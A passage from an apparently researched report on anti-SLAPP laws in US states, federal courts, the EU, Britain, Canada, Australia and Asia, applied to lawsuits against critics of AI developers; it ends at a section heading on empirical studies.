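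Commercial evaluators that keep their findings private may be unable to use an anti-SLAPP motion. DoubleVerify sold advertisers confidential reports on websites, and one report labelled the sites of FilmOn, a video company, as containing adult content and copyright infringement. When FilmOn sued, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the state's anti-SLAPP statute, section 425.16, did not protect the reports, because DoubleVerify had sent them only to paying clients for their own business purposes. An AI evaluator that publishes its results is therefore more likely to have the motion available than one that sells them under a confidentiality agreement. Qualified privilege may still protect the private report, but it does not give the evaluator a quick way to end the lawsuit.

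The exemption works differently under the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a 2020 model law that 17 states have enacted in some version. The act does not protect a business against claims over communications "related to" its own sale of goods or services, whether or not they concern a competitor. If an evaluator published a developer's poor test results in an advertisement for its testing service, it could lose protection under the uniform act but keep it in California. The evaluator would be safer if it published the findings separately from its sales material.

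### The uniform act, New York and weaker laws

The uniform act follows the California model but adds deadlines. A speaker normally has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file the motion. The judge should hear it within 60 days of filing and rule within 60 days of the hearing, so without extensions the speaker should have a ruling within about six months. Filing the motion pauses all proceedings between the two sides, not just discovery, though the judge can allow limited discovery if a party needs specific information to meet its burden.

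A speaker who files an anti-SLAPP motion must show that the lawsuit is based on speech about a matter of public concern. The company must then produce some evidence for each element of its claim. Even if it does, the speaker can still win by showing that the claim is legally insufficient or that the undisputed facts defeat it. The judge must award legal fees to a speaker who wins. If the company withdraws the lawsuit after the speaker files the motion, the speaker can still ask for a ruling and fees.

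Legislators chose these tests partly to protect claimants' right to a jury. Washington's supreme court struck down the state's earlier anti-SLAPP law in 2015 because it required judges to decide disputed facts before trial. In 2021 Washington became the first state to enact the uniform act, which relies on tests that judges already use to end cases without a trial. Crolla (2026) points out in *Topic Summary*, a memorandum for Wyoming legislators, that judges normally decide whether the facts are in dispute after both sides have had discovery, so deciding that question during a freeze could still deprive a claimant of a fair hearing.

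New York went further in 2020, when it extended its law from suits by people seeking permits, zoning changes and similar government approvals to suits over statements in a public forum on any issue of public interest. Even a private person who sues over such a statement must now prove actual malice. Elsewhere, a mid-level engineer whom a critic wrongly accused of hiding test results would usually have to prove only negligence. The New York rule protects critics, but it leaves private people with little remedy against careless accusations.

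New York courts do not treat all online speech as a public issue. Vick and Prather contrast two cases about accusations of sexual misconduct. In one, a woman wrote to dozens of people in the music industry about a prominent saxophonist, and a federal judge required him to prove actual malice. In the other, the defendants made their accusation in comments on the plaintiff's Facebook post about his daughter's birthday, and a state appeals court treated the dispute as a private matter. Speakers covered by New York's anti-SLAPP law get a freeze on discovery, and they recover their legal fees if the case lacked a substantial basis, according to *Sue First, Lose Later* (2026), an article whose author had used the law to defeat a suit against him.

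Other states offer less, as the table shows.

| Law | Speech it covers | Discovery after the motion | Fees for a winning speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Speech on a public issue | Frozen, with exceptions | Mandatory |
| Uniform act | Speech on a matter of public concern | Frozen, with exceptions | Mandatory |
| New York | Speech on an issue of public interest | Frozen, with exceptions | Mandatory if the suit lacked a substantial basis |
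| Texas | Speech on a matter of public concern, with many exemptions | Frozen, with exceptions | Mandatory |
| Massachusetts | Petitioning the government | Frozen, with exceptions | Mandatory |
| Virginia | Statements on matters of public concern | No special procedure | At the judge's discretion |

Massachusetts's anti-SLAPP statute is more likely to protect a researcher who urges legislators to regulate a dangerous model than one who only warns its users. Virginia grants speakers immunity from liability for many statements on public matters but has no special motion for claiming it early, so they may have to pay for much of their defense before the immunity helps them.

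In 2019, Texas narrowed its anti-SLAPP law to exempt employers' suits against workers for taking trade secrets and suits to enforce non-disparagement agreements. A former employee who criticised a Texas AI company could therefore use the law's motion to dismiss against a libel claim, but not against a claim that she broke a non-disparagement agreement.

In Florida, filing an anti-SLAPP motion is risky because a speaker who loses it may have to pay the claimant's legal fees. In Illinois, the state supreme court held in 2024 that the anti-SLAPP law did not protect an investigative report unless the report sought government action. Legislators responded with an amendment, signed in August 2025, that extended the law to press reporting on matters of public concern, according to the governor's office (*Gov. Pritzker Signs Anti-SLAPP Bill to Safeguard Freedom of the Press*, 2025).

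### The states without a law

As of December 2026, 40 states and the District of Columbia have anti-SLAPP laws, and the Reporters Committee's *Anti-SLAPP Legal Guide* lists the same 40 states. Vick and Prather counted 38 states and the District in September 2025. Michigan's first law took effect in March 2026 and South Dakota's in July, and no later addition has surfaced. Missouri also adopted the uniform act that July, but it was already counted because it had a weak law. Crolla counted 39 states in April, apparently leaving out one that the committee includes.

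The ten states without an anti-SLAPP law are Alabama, Alaska, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, North Dakota, South Carolina, West Virginia, Wisconsin and Wyoming. None is home to a major frontier developer. But North Carolina has a large cluster of universities and technology companies, Microsoft has built AI data centres in Wisconsin, and xAI has powered its Memphis data centres partly from gas turbines across the border in Mississippi. Researchers and residents who criticise these companies may therefore live in a state with no special motion. Wyoming's legislature is studying a law.

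A company can always sue critics where they live, and sometimes where their words caused harm. In *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984), the Supreme Court let a New York woman sue an Ohio magazine publisher in New Hampshire, the only state where she still had time to sue. The magazine sold thousands of copies there each month. A blogger with no particular connection to New Hampshire would have a better argument than Hustler did against being sued there. New Hampshire's supreme court advised legislators in 1994 that a proposed anti-SLAPP law would violate the state's right to a jury trial.

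### Why federal judges disagree

A strong state anti-SLAPP law may protect speakers much less if the company sues in federal court. Federal courts can hear a libel case between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. Judges then apply state law to substantive questions, such as what counts as libel, but follow federal rules of procedure. Anti-SLAPP laws are hard to classify as substance or procedure because they create a procedure for ending lawsuits and also change who owes money to whom.

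Federal rules give a defendant two main ways to win before trial. Under Rule 12, a judge dismisses a complaint that would fail even if its factual allegations were true. Under Rule 56, a judge rules for a party when the evidence leaves no genuine factual dispute, normally after discovery. Neither rule requires a claimant to produce evidence at the outset that they will probably win. In 2015, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the District's anti-SLAPP motion could not apply in federal court because it added a requirement that these rules do not contain.

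The federal appeals courts for the Second, Fifth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits have also refused to apply at least one state's anti-SLAPP motion, while those for the First and Ninth have allowed such motions. The First Circuit argued that refusing to apply the state law would encourage claimants to file in federal court to avoid it. Each ruling concerns a particular statute, so courts within a circuit may treat different states' laws differently. The Tenth Circuit refused to apply New Mexico's law, but federal trial judges in that circuit have applied those of Colorado and Kansas.

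The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, kept the anti-SLAPP motion but adapted it to the federal rules. If the speaker argues that the complaint is legally inadequate, the judge applies the Rule 12 test. If she challenges the company's evidence, the judge applies Rule 56 and allows the company discovery first. Under this approach, Judge Charles Breyer used California's statute to strike most of X's claims against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. But the speaker loses much of the protection the motion gives in state court, because she can no longer force the company to produce evidence while discovery is paused.

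Speakers then lost another protection in the San Diego pizza dispute. After losing his motion, the marketing agency's owner appealed immediately, as Ninth Circuit precedent had allowed since 2003. Eleven judges reheard the issue and unanimously dismissed the appeal in October 2025 (*Gopher Media LLC v. Melone*, 2025). Chief Judge Mary Murguia's majority opinion held that federal law gives no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge denies a California anti-SLAPP motion. She reasoned that the ruling on the motion depends too heavily on the merits of the case, and that a speaker who eventually wins can still recover fees. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal on a disputed question of law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted.

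Under the ruling, honest speakers may now have to go through a full trial before a higher court corrects a mistake. But the earlier rule also helped people who wanted to delay a case. According to Praskievicz, the agency's owner filed his motion more than two years after the shop brought its claims, with a trial approaching.

Murguia's opinion assumed, without deciding, that California's statute applies in federal court. Two judges wrote separately that its motion and fee provisions do apply, and four wrote that the statute is a state procedure that federal courts should not apply. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in June 2026.

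In January 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Berk v. Choy* that federal courts cannot apply a Delaware law requiring patients who sue for medical malpractice to file a doctor's statement supporting the claim. The Court reasoned that the federal rules already settle what a claimant must provide at the start of a case. Chance and Cuff (2026) explain in *Supreme Court Ruling Signals Trouble Ahead for Anti-SLAPP Statutes in Federal Court* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion followed the principle that a valid federal rule prevails when it "answers the question in dispute".

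A company facing a California anti-SLAPP motion must support its claim with evidence earlier than the federal rules require, much as a patient in Delaware had to. The Ninth Circuit has already softened that requirement, so its version of the motion conflicts less sharply with the federal rules than the state version does. *Brief in Opposition of Respondents* (Schnitzer, Randazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Los Angeles observed in March 2026 that *Berk* had not directly overruled the Ninth Circuit's precedents. Those precedents still bind trial judges in California, but *Berk* makes them much easier to challenge.

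The right to recover fees has a better chance of surviving in federal court, because a rule about when a judge may dismiss a case does not determine who pays the lawyers. Judge Liman, a federal judge in New York, had refused to apply the state's fee provision but changed his mind in 2026, citing *Berk* among his reasons, according to the law firm Vedder Price. New York's law helps defendants here because it lets them claim fees separately from the special motion. The uniform act awards fees on the motion itself, so a federal judge who refuses to hear the motion may have no basis for awarding them.

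After the YouTuber Spencer Cornelia investigated a self-styled wealth coach, the coach sued him. Cornelia won under the ordinary summary judgment test (Rule 56), and the Ninth Circuit then held that Nevada's anti-SLAPP law also protected him, which allowed him to seek his legal fees. One filing put these at $600,000, although the trial judge had not yet awarded any. The coach asked the Supreme Court to decide whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court, but on 5 October 2026 it declined to hear *Wealthy, Inc. v. Spencer Cornelia* (2026), leaving the lower courts divided on the question.

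A developer headquartered in California cannot always sue in federal court. For federal jurisdiction, a corporation is a citizen of both the state where it has its headquarters and the state where it incorporated. If the developer sues a Californian only for libel, the case therefore belongs in state court, where section 425.16 applies in full. The developer could sue in federal court if the defendant had moved to another state, or if it added a related federal claim, such as a claim that the defendant published its trade secrets.

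Defendants sometimes prefer federal court too. When a radio host sued OpenAI in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement, OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Georgia's anti-SLAPP motion is unavailable. In *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, Vu (2025) thought the choice notable, though defendants often regard federal judges as more sceptical of libel claims. OpenAI eventually won in a Georgia state court without the motion.

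### One blog post in three courts

In the earlier example, a former employee posted that her company had released a model before finishing its promised tests. Here we assume that the post is true, that the company is a public figure, and that it sues her only for libel. The times and costs below are illustrative and use the same figures as the earlier model of a speaker's decision.

If she lives in California, the company sues in state court and she files the special motion. The company submits a statement from a manager who insists the tests were complete, but has no evidence that she doubted her post. The judge strikes the claim after four months, and the company never sees her messages. Her defence costs $60,000, of which she recovers $48,000.

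Suppose instead that she has moved to Washington, D.C., and the company sues her in federal court there. The District has an anti-SLAPP law, but Kavanaugh's 2015 ruling prevents her from using the motion it provides. She asks for dismissal under Rule 12, and the judge has to assume that the tests were complete, as the company alleges. She can still win at this stage if the company alleges no facts suggesting that she knew they were complete. In that case, she will have spent perhaps six months and $60,000, and she won't recover any of the money.

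But the complaint may quote a colleague's message telling her that the tests were done. The judge could then let the case continue, even if she had good reason to think the colleague was wrong. In discovery, the company asks for her drafts and her conversations with other employees and reporters. She wins under Rule 56 after two years and $300,000 in expenses, once the evidence shows that she believed what she wrote.

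If she lives in Wisconsin and the company sues in state court there, she also has to rely on ordinary motions. The case could end early if the complaint is inadequate, but otherwise it will probably go through discovery and cost about as much as the federal case. She could ask the judge to penalise the company for a frivolous claim, but many weak claims are not frivolous.

| | California state court | Federal court in Washington, D.C. | Wisconsin state court |
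|---|---|---|---|
| What the company needs to survive the first motion | Evidence for every element | Plausible allegations | Adequate allegations |
| Discovery before that ruling | Frozen, with narrow exceptions | No automatic freeze | No automatic freeze |
| If she loses the first motion | Immediate appeal, and the claim waits | Usually no appeal until the end | Appeal only with permission |
| Time until she wins | 4 months | 6 months to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years |
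| Her own cost after winning | $12,000 | $60,000 to $300,000 | $60,000 to $300,000 |

The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much each part of the law helps. Without these protections, the speaker falls silent once the chance of a suit exceeds about 6%. Early dismissal and fee recovery together raise that threshold to above 60%. Early dismissal alone would raise it to 25%, because a suit would then cost her $60,000 plus an expected $20,000 in damages.

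Fee recovery without early dismissal also gives a threshold of 25%, because recovering 80% of $300,000 leaves the same $60,000 to pay. A speaker in a New York federal court may be in roughly this position after *Berk*. But she would have to pay the $300,000 first, so early dismissal is worth much more to someone with few savings.

### What the motion does not stop

A speaker cannot file an anti-SLAPP motion in response to a letter that only threatens a lawsuit. The uniform act applies only to claims in a civil action, and California's motion also requires a lawsuit. Someone who receives a threat must therefore decide whether to delete the post before the law offers any help, and generally cannot recover what a lawyer charges for advice. If the critic sues over the threat in California, the company could file its own anti-SLAPP motion and recover its fees from the critic, because courts there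 treat a letter sent in serious, good-faith contemplation of a lawsuit as protected petitioning. That protection does not extend to letters that amount to extortion.

A strong anti-SLAPP law can still weaken the threat, because a company that knows it may have to pay the critic's legal fees has more reason not to sue. The Dawn Project and Techdirt each defied a company's legal threat, but they had money or legal help, and a critic who has never heard of section 425.16 won't be reassured by it.

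Anti-SLAPP laws also mostly do not cover subpoenas to people who are not parties to a lawsuit. OpenAI made no legal claim against Encode or The Midas Project when it demanded their documents, so they had no claim to strike. A California appeals court held in 2008 that a subpoena seeking the identities of anonymous bloggers was not a claim subject to an anti-SLAPP motion. California legislators responded with a narrow rule that lets some anonymous online speakers recover legal fees after defeating a subpoena from an out-of-state case. Virginia judges can award legal fees when they quash a subpoena under that state's anti-SLAPP law. Neither rule would have helped the nonprofits much, because OpenAI's subpoenas came from a federal lawsuit in California and did not seek to identify an anonymous speaker.

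Claims based on a signed contract are harder to defeat. If a company sues a former employee for breaking a non-disparagement agreement, she can probably show that the claim arises from her speech, but the agreement and her post may be all the evidence the company then needs. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the California Supreme Court explained that someone who validly agrees not to speak in effect gives up the statute's protection if they break the agreement. The former employee would have to challenge the contract itself, for example by arguing that California law forbids the company to stop her from disclosing unlawful acts at work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate defeated X's contract claim because X could not show a loss it was entitled to recover, but a former employee might not have that defence if her contract fixes a financial penalty in advance.

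Many employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration. A California appeals court held in 2006 that the anti-SLAPP motion does not apply to claims in arbitration. An arbitrator may dismiss a weak claim early, but the speaker has no automatic freeze on discovery, no right to fees under the statute and very limited grounds for appeal. Hearings are usually closed to the public, so other employees may never learn that the company brought a claim.

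## Anti-SLAPP law in Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia and Asia

If a developer sues a critic in London, Dublin or Seoul, the critic cannot use American anti-SLAPP motions. Most legislators outside the United States have been more cautious than California's about ending lawsuits early. Ontario and British Columbia are the main exceptions, because judges there can dismiss even claims that might succeed at trial.

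### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024), usually known as the Anti-SLAPP Directive, gave member states until 7 May 2026 to put its minimum standards into their own law. It protects people and organisations sued over statements or activities on a matter of public interest, including public health and safety. Its preamble mentions researchers, whistleblowers and the safety of products, so a post about an AI model's failed safety tests would easily qualify. The directive also covers companies that help a speaker publish, such as the hosting services that the former chief executive of Premise Data sued along with Jack Poulson.

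Article 2 limits the directive to civil and commercial cases with cross-border implications. Under Article 5, a case has such implications unless both sides are domiciled in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant is there too. If a Californian developer sued a Berlin researcher in Berlin over an online post, the researcher would be covered because the developer is based abroad. If the developer's German subsidiary sued, the researcher could argue that the case was cross-border because people in other countries had read the post. But under the preamble, judges should decide the question "irrespective of the means of communication used", so publishing online may not be enough by itself.

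Articles 11 and 12 of the EU's anti-SLAPP directive require states to let judges dismiss "manifestly unfounded" claims at the earliest possible stage. Once the speaker applies for dismissal, the claimant has to substantiate the claim enough for the judge to assess it. The speaker does not have to show that the claimant had a bad motive. The directive leaves each country to define "manifestly unfounded". *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026), written by the leaders of a group of scholars monitoring the directive, reports doubts that early dismissal will achieve much, because courts rarely find a claim manifestly unfounded. A claimant whose case is dismissed early must have a right of appeal, but states can choose whether to let the speaker appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss.

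The rules on costs and penalties in Articles 14 and 15 apply only to abusive proceedings, which pursue unfounded claims mainly to prevent, restrict or punish public participation. Signs of abuse include excessive demands, several suits over similar matters, threats, and choosing a court in bad faith. A claim can be partly valid and still abusive, for example if a company demands a huge sum for a minor wrong. The claimant may then have to pay the speaker's full legal costs, unless they are excessive, whereas in countries such as Germany the winner normally recovers only fees set by a statutory scale.

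Article 10 lets a judge order the claimant to provide security, usually a deposit or guarantee, for the speaker's estimated costs. This makes a speaker who wins more likely to be repaid, but it does not pay her lawyer during the case.

The directive also protects people who have been falsely accused. Its preamble says judges should not apply the safeguards where, for example, a speaker fabricated allegations to damage the claimant's reputation. It also says a well-founded claim is not abusive.

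Articles 16 and 17 cover suits brought outside the EU. A member state's courts must refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against someone domiciled in the EU if the foreign case was manifestly unfounded or abusive under that state's law. If a developer based outside the EU brings an abusive suit in Texas against a researcher in Vilnius, the researcher can also sue the developer in Lithuania for the resulting costs and damage. She must first wait for an enforceable final decision in the foreign case, according to van Houtert and Pasqua, while Slovenia allows compensation for damage but not costs. To collect, she would need to find assets of the developer that she could reach.

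### Which countries have put it into force

Van Houtert and Pasqua's *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (2026) records that only seven EU member states had final laws by that date. On 15 July, the European Commission began proceedings against 14 others that had not reported complete measures, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

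| Position in 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Final law by 7 May | Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Unfinished in May, but not among the 14 in July | Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Poland |
| Commission proceedings in July | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
| Not bound by the directive | Denmark |

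A country absent from the Commission's list did not necessarily have a complete law. Finland's parliament had passed its law before the deadline, but Poland's draft had not yet reached parliament.

Croatia's parliament adopted its anti-SLAPP law on 10 June (Delač, 2026, *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi*). A Greek parliamentary committee approved a bill on 30 July (Cretalive, 2026, *Ψηφίσθηκε στην Επιτροπή το νομοσχέδιο Ενσωμάτωσης της Οδηγίας για SLAPPs αγωγές*). Italy's government has since issued a decree, but campaigners complain that it leaves nine in ten cases unprotected (OBCT, *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*).

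Press-freedom groups say most SLAPPs are domestic, so a law that covers only cross-border suits misses most of them. Lithuania and Slovenia extended their final laws to domestic cases, as did the drafts in Belgium, Croatia and Spain. Sweden kept the cross-border limit, as did the German and Finnish drafts. Austria's draft also covers domestic cases, but Komarova (2026) reports in *Austria* that the government has cut the maximum penalty for abusive claimants from 100 times the value of the claim to three times. A rich company could see that as a small addition to its legal bill.

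Among the countries that have not finished implementing the directive, Ireland may matter most to AI critics, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have European subsidiaries in Dublin. X has sued Media Matters there. A 2026 Irish act allows early dismissal of defamation claims, but those provisions were not yet in force in May, and a separate bill was to cover privacy and data protection claims. An American critic sued in Dublin would benefit from the Irish rules, since the directive's safeguards in EU courts also apply to speakers who live outside the EU.

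A critic in a country that missed the deadline cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. The judge must interpret national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but cannot add a procedure that the legislature did not create.

A company can also avoid the directive by using criminal law, which the directive does not cover. Defamation is still a crime in many member states, and in some of them the offended person can start the prosecution. In Austria, defamation in the mass media can carry up to a year in prison. Komarova cites a count by the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe in which 20% of recorded SLAPPs were criminal cases. Croatia's new law and Austria's draft do not cover criminal cases either.

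### Britain: a law about economic crime

The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020. England and Wales have had anti-SLAPP rules since June 2025, under sections 194 and 195 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. A claim counts as a SLAPP under the Act only if it meets four conditions:

- the claimant's behaviour restrains the defendant's speech or is intended to
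- the information has to do with economic crime
- the defendant disclosed it at least partly to serve the public interest in fighting economic crime
- the claimant intends to cause distress, expense or other harm beyond what is normal in properly conducted litigation

Most AI safety criticism fails the second condition, because someone who reports that a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, or that a developer cut its tests short, is not usually reporting an economic crime. A critic might meet the condition if they reasonably believed that the developer had deceived investors about its tests, since fraud is on the Act's list of offences. The list also covers conduct abroad that would be an offence in the United Kingdom.

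New court rules put these provisions into practice. A judge can strike out a SLAPP claim unless the claimant shows that it will probably succeed at trial. A speaker who loses the case normally does not have to pay the claimant's costs, although the loser usually does in other cases.

The High Court first applied the rules in March 2026. Dan Neidle, a former head of tax at a large law firm, had published an article calling a tax scheme's claims nonsense and criticising Setu Kamal, a barrister who worked with the scheme's promoters. Kamal sued him for £8 million. Collins Rice (2026), in *Setu Kamal v Tax Policy Associates Ltd & Anor*, ruled for Neidle without a trial because Kamal had no real prospect of defeating the defence of honest opinion. She also held that the claim was a SLAPP and said she would have struck it out on that ground if necessary.

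Neidle's victory cost at least £146,000 and took eight months, according to a campaigner quoted in the International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression*. That is about three times the $60,000 assumed for early dismissal in the earlier model, even though Kamal represented himself. The SLAPP rules may account for part of the expense. The judge needed 59 paragraphs to end the case on ordinary grounds and 117 to deal with the SLAPP application, according to Inforrm's *SLAPPs* (2026), an article on a British media-law blog.

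A bill now before Parliament would remove the economic-crime limit and cover speech on any matter of public interest in England and Wales. The Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale introduced the UK Parliament's *Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation (No. 2) Bill* in June 2026. The government announced its support on 27 November, when the House of Commons approved the bill in principle, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny* (2026). Private members' bills usually fail without government support, so this one has a good chance of becoming law.

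The bill would bring AI safety criticism within the rules, but it would keep the requirement that the claimant intend harm beyond that of ordinary litigation. Suppose a developer hires polite solicitors, sues a London evaluator once, claims a plausible sum and meets every deadline. The evaluator might be unable to show abuse even if the claim were weak, and the ordinary cost of an English libel case could still ruin her. Inforrm likewise argues that a malicious claimant does not need to misbehave, because libel cases are burdensome enough when both sides follow the rules. Before striking out a claim, the judge would also have to find that the public interest favours doing so, which the present rules do not require.

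Inforrm also complains, largely correctly, that the bill does nothing about threats made before a lawsuit. The bill lets a judge treat earlier letters as evidence of abuse, but only after the company has sued. If a letter persuades the evaluator to delete her report, no judge will consider the letter. The NUJ, the British journalists' union, supports the bill but wants Parliament to strengthen it.

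Baroness Stowell, a Conservative peer, introduced a different bill in the House of Lords that follows Canadian law and would not require a speaker to show abuse. In *The Anti-SLAPP Bill*, the media barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2026) criticised her bill for imitating "a flawed Canadian precedent" and predicted that it would itself produce long, meritless litigation.

### Canada: weighing the harm against the speech

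Ontario's anti-SLAPP law, section 137.1 of the Courts of Justice Act, dates from 2015. A speaker who asks a judge to dismiss a claim must first show that it arises from expression on a matter of public interest. The claimant can then keep the case alive only by satisfying the judge on three points:

- there are grounds to believe that the claim has substantial merit
- there are grounds to believe that the speaker has no valid defence
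- the harm from the expression is serious enough that the public interest in letting the case continue outweighs the public interest in protecting the expression

The last requirement is the main difference from California's law. A California judge must let a claim proceed if the company has enough evidence for each element, however trivial its loss, but an Ontario judge can dismiss a claim that might succeed at trial because the harm is too slight to justify restricting the speech.

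A former employee in Toronto might write on her blog, which has 200 readers, that an AI developer completed none of its promised tests, although she has seen records showing that it completed half. In California, the developer could use those records as the evidence of actual malice it needs to defeat her anti-SLAPP motion. In Ontario, the judge could still dismiss the claim if the developer showed no sign of losing customers, investors or staff. But a deliberate falsehood deserves less protection than an honest mistake, so she could not count on winning.

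The Supreme Court of Canada explained the test in *1704604 Ontario Ltd. v. Pointes Protection Association* (2020). A residents' group had opposed a housing development and later signed an agreement limiting how it could challenge the project. When its president testified that the development would damage wetlands, the developer sued for breach of contract, seeking C$6 million. The Court dismissed the suit. Justice Suzanne Côté held that the agreement did not forbid the testimony and that, in any case, the public interest in protecting it outweighed the developer's speculative harm. She treated this weighing as the central part of the test.

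The reasoning in *Pointes* could help former employees who signed non-disparagement agreements. In Ontario, unlike in California, a company that proves a breach of the agreement would also have to show that its harm outweighs the value of the warning.

The same test can protect a claimant's reputation. On the day it decided *Pointes*, the Court ruled five to four in *Bent v. Platnick* that a doctor could continue his libel suit against a lawyer. She had accused him, in an email to other lawyers, of misrepresenting medical reports in insurance cases. The email leaked, and he lost much of his work. An engineer falsely accused of hiding test results could make a similar argument.

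Filing the Ontario motion stops every other step in the case until all appeals on the motion are over. A speaker who wins normally recovers her full legal costs, and one who loses normally does not have to pay the claimant's. The weighing can become expensive, however, because each side has to produce evidence of harm and motive. In 2023 Ontario's appeal court tried to limit these costs by saying they should generally not exceed C$50,000 for one motion. Tomlinson's warning about long litigation therefore has some basis, though a motion at that price is much cheaper than a trial.

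British Columbia adopted almost the same test in its Protection of Public Participation Act of 2019, the law that failed to end Proctorio's suit against Ian Linkletter. Quebec, where Montreal is a major centre of AI research, deals with SLAPPs through a general rule against abusive proceedings.

The tests compare as follows.

| Law | Must the speaker show abuse? | What keeps the claim alive | Costs if the speaker wins |
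|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Evidence for every element | Claimant pays her fees for the motion |
| EU directive, early dismissal | No | A claim that is not manifestly unfounded | National rules, with full costs if the suit was abusive |
| England and Wales now | Yes, and a link to economic crime | Probable success at trial | Claimant usually pays most of them |
| Whittingdale Bill | Yes | Probable success, or a public interest in continuing | Claimant usually pays, possibly on a more generous scale |
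| Ontario and British Columbia | No | Merit, no valid defence, and harm that outweighs the speech | Claimant normally pays in full |

### Australia: most companies cannot sue

Since 2006, Australia's largely uniform defamation laws have barred most companies from suing. The exceptions are non-profit bodies and businesses with fewer than ten employees that are not part of a larger group. No frontier developer could therefore bring an ordinary defamation claim there.

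The rule does not apply to individuals, so an executive or engineer whom a critic identifies can still sue. A developer can also sue for injurious falsehood, but it must prove that the statement was false, that the critic acted with malice and that the developer lost money. These requirements are close to those an American public figure faces. The rule does not affect contract and confidentiality claims.

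The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, also has a Protection of Public Participation Act, passed in 2008. If someone sues over public participation for an improper purpose, a court can impose a financial penalty. The penalty goes to the territory's government, so it may deter a company from suing but doesn't compensate the speaker.

### Asia: when a true statement can be a crime

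In South Korea and Japan, a critic can face prosecution as well as a civil suit. Under South Korea's Criminal Act, publicly making a factual claim that damages someone's reputation carries up to two years in prison if the claim is true and up to five if it is false. A true statement is lawful if the speaker made it solely for the public interest. In 2021, the Constitutional Court voted five to four to uphold the punishment of true statements, and in late 2025 President Lee Jae-myung asked his justice ministry to consider abolishing it.

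Japan's Penal Code allows up to three years in prison for defamation, whether or not the statement is true. A speaker escapes punishment by showing that the matter concerned the public interest, that she spoke solely for the public benefit and that the statement was true. In 1969 the Supreme Court also excused speakers who wrongly believed their statement was true but had reliable grounds for believing it.

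A researcher who accurately reports a model's dangerous behaviour would have a good defence in either country. But a former employee who had quarrelled with her manager might have to explain her motives to the police. Under American law, her motives could not make a true warning about safety unlawful.

The Philippines has had an anti-SLAPP rule since 2010, but only for cases connected with enforcing environmental laws. The rule might protect a resident sued for opposing a data centre's water use, but it would not protect an evaluator sued for reporting that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Thailand took a broader approach in 2019 by letting judges dismiss private criminal prosecutions brought in bad faith to harass the defendant. Unlike the EU directive, this rule covers criminal defamation, but not cases brought by public prosecutors.

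Several leading AI developers are based in China, where companies can sue for damage to their reputation. Tesla has won such suits there against car owners who publicly complained about its brakes.

### Where a developer could sue over one post

A developer may be able to sue in any of several countries over a post that people around the world can read. Suppose a researcher in Boston writes that a San Francisco company hid a dangerous test result. The company can sue her in Massachusetts, where she lives. It might also be able to sue in California, because in *Calder v. Jones* (1984) the US Supreme Court let a Californian sue Florida journalists in her home state over an article about her life and work there. Massachusetts would usually suit the company better, because its anti-SLAPP law is much narrower than California's.

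Foreign courts vary in how readily they would hear the case. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court held that online defamation occurs where people download the material, so a Melbourne businessman could sue an American publisher in Australia. The San Francisco company could not use that rule because it is too large to sue for defamation in Australia, but an executive with a reputation there could. English courts would probably refuse the case because England is not clearly the most suitable place for it. In 2018, Canada's Supreme Court stopped an Ontario suit against the Israeli newspaper Haaretz because Israel was clearly a more appropriate place to hear it, even though people in Ontario had read the article.

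If the researcher lived in Berlin, the company could sue her in Germany for all the harm the post caused. EU rules would also let it sue in any other member state where people could read the post, but only for the harm in that state. A subsidiary that does most of its business in Ireland could seek damages there for all of its own losses. A company can therefore start several cases over one post, though the Anti-SLAPP Directive treats that as a sign of abuse.

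The SPEECH Act protects American critics who lose defamation cases abroad. An American court can enforce the judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or if the critic would have lost under American law too. The foreign court must also have had a fair basis, by American standards, for hearing the case.

In 2013, the Fifth Circuit applied the Act in the case of Doug Handshoe, a Mississippi blogger. The owners of a Canadian hotel had won about C$427,000 from him in a Nova Scotia court, where he did not defend himself. The Fifth Circuit refused to enforce the judgment because Canadian law gave him less protection and the owners had not shown that they would have won in Mississippi.

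A critic can ask an American court to declare a foreign judgment unenforceable before the claimant tries to enforce it in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation did this after an Australian court ordered it to remove an article mocking a company's patent, and it won in a California federal court in 2017. A critic who defeats an attempt to enforce a foreign judgment can also recover her legal fees for the American proceedings, but not the cost of defending herself abroad.

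The SPEECH Act does not stop a foreign lawsuit, so Media Matters still has to deal with X's suits in Ireland and Singapore. It also does not protect a critic's bank account or house in another country. The Act applies to defamation and similar claims about harmful speech, so a developer that wins a foreign judgment for breach of confidence or contract may still be able to collect in the United States.

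## Court records and before-and-after studies: do anti-SLAPP laws protect speakers?

The provisions of anti-SLAPP laws vary widely. Researchers have used two methods to test whether the laws help speakers in practice. Some count lawsuits and motions in court records. Others track whether employee reviews, news coverage and company behaviour changed after a state adopted a law.

### What counts as a SLAPP

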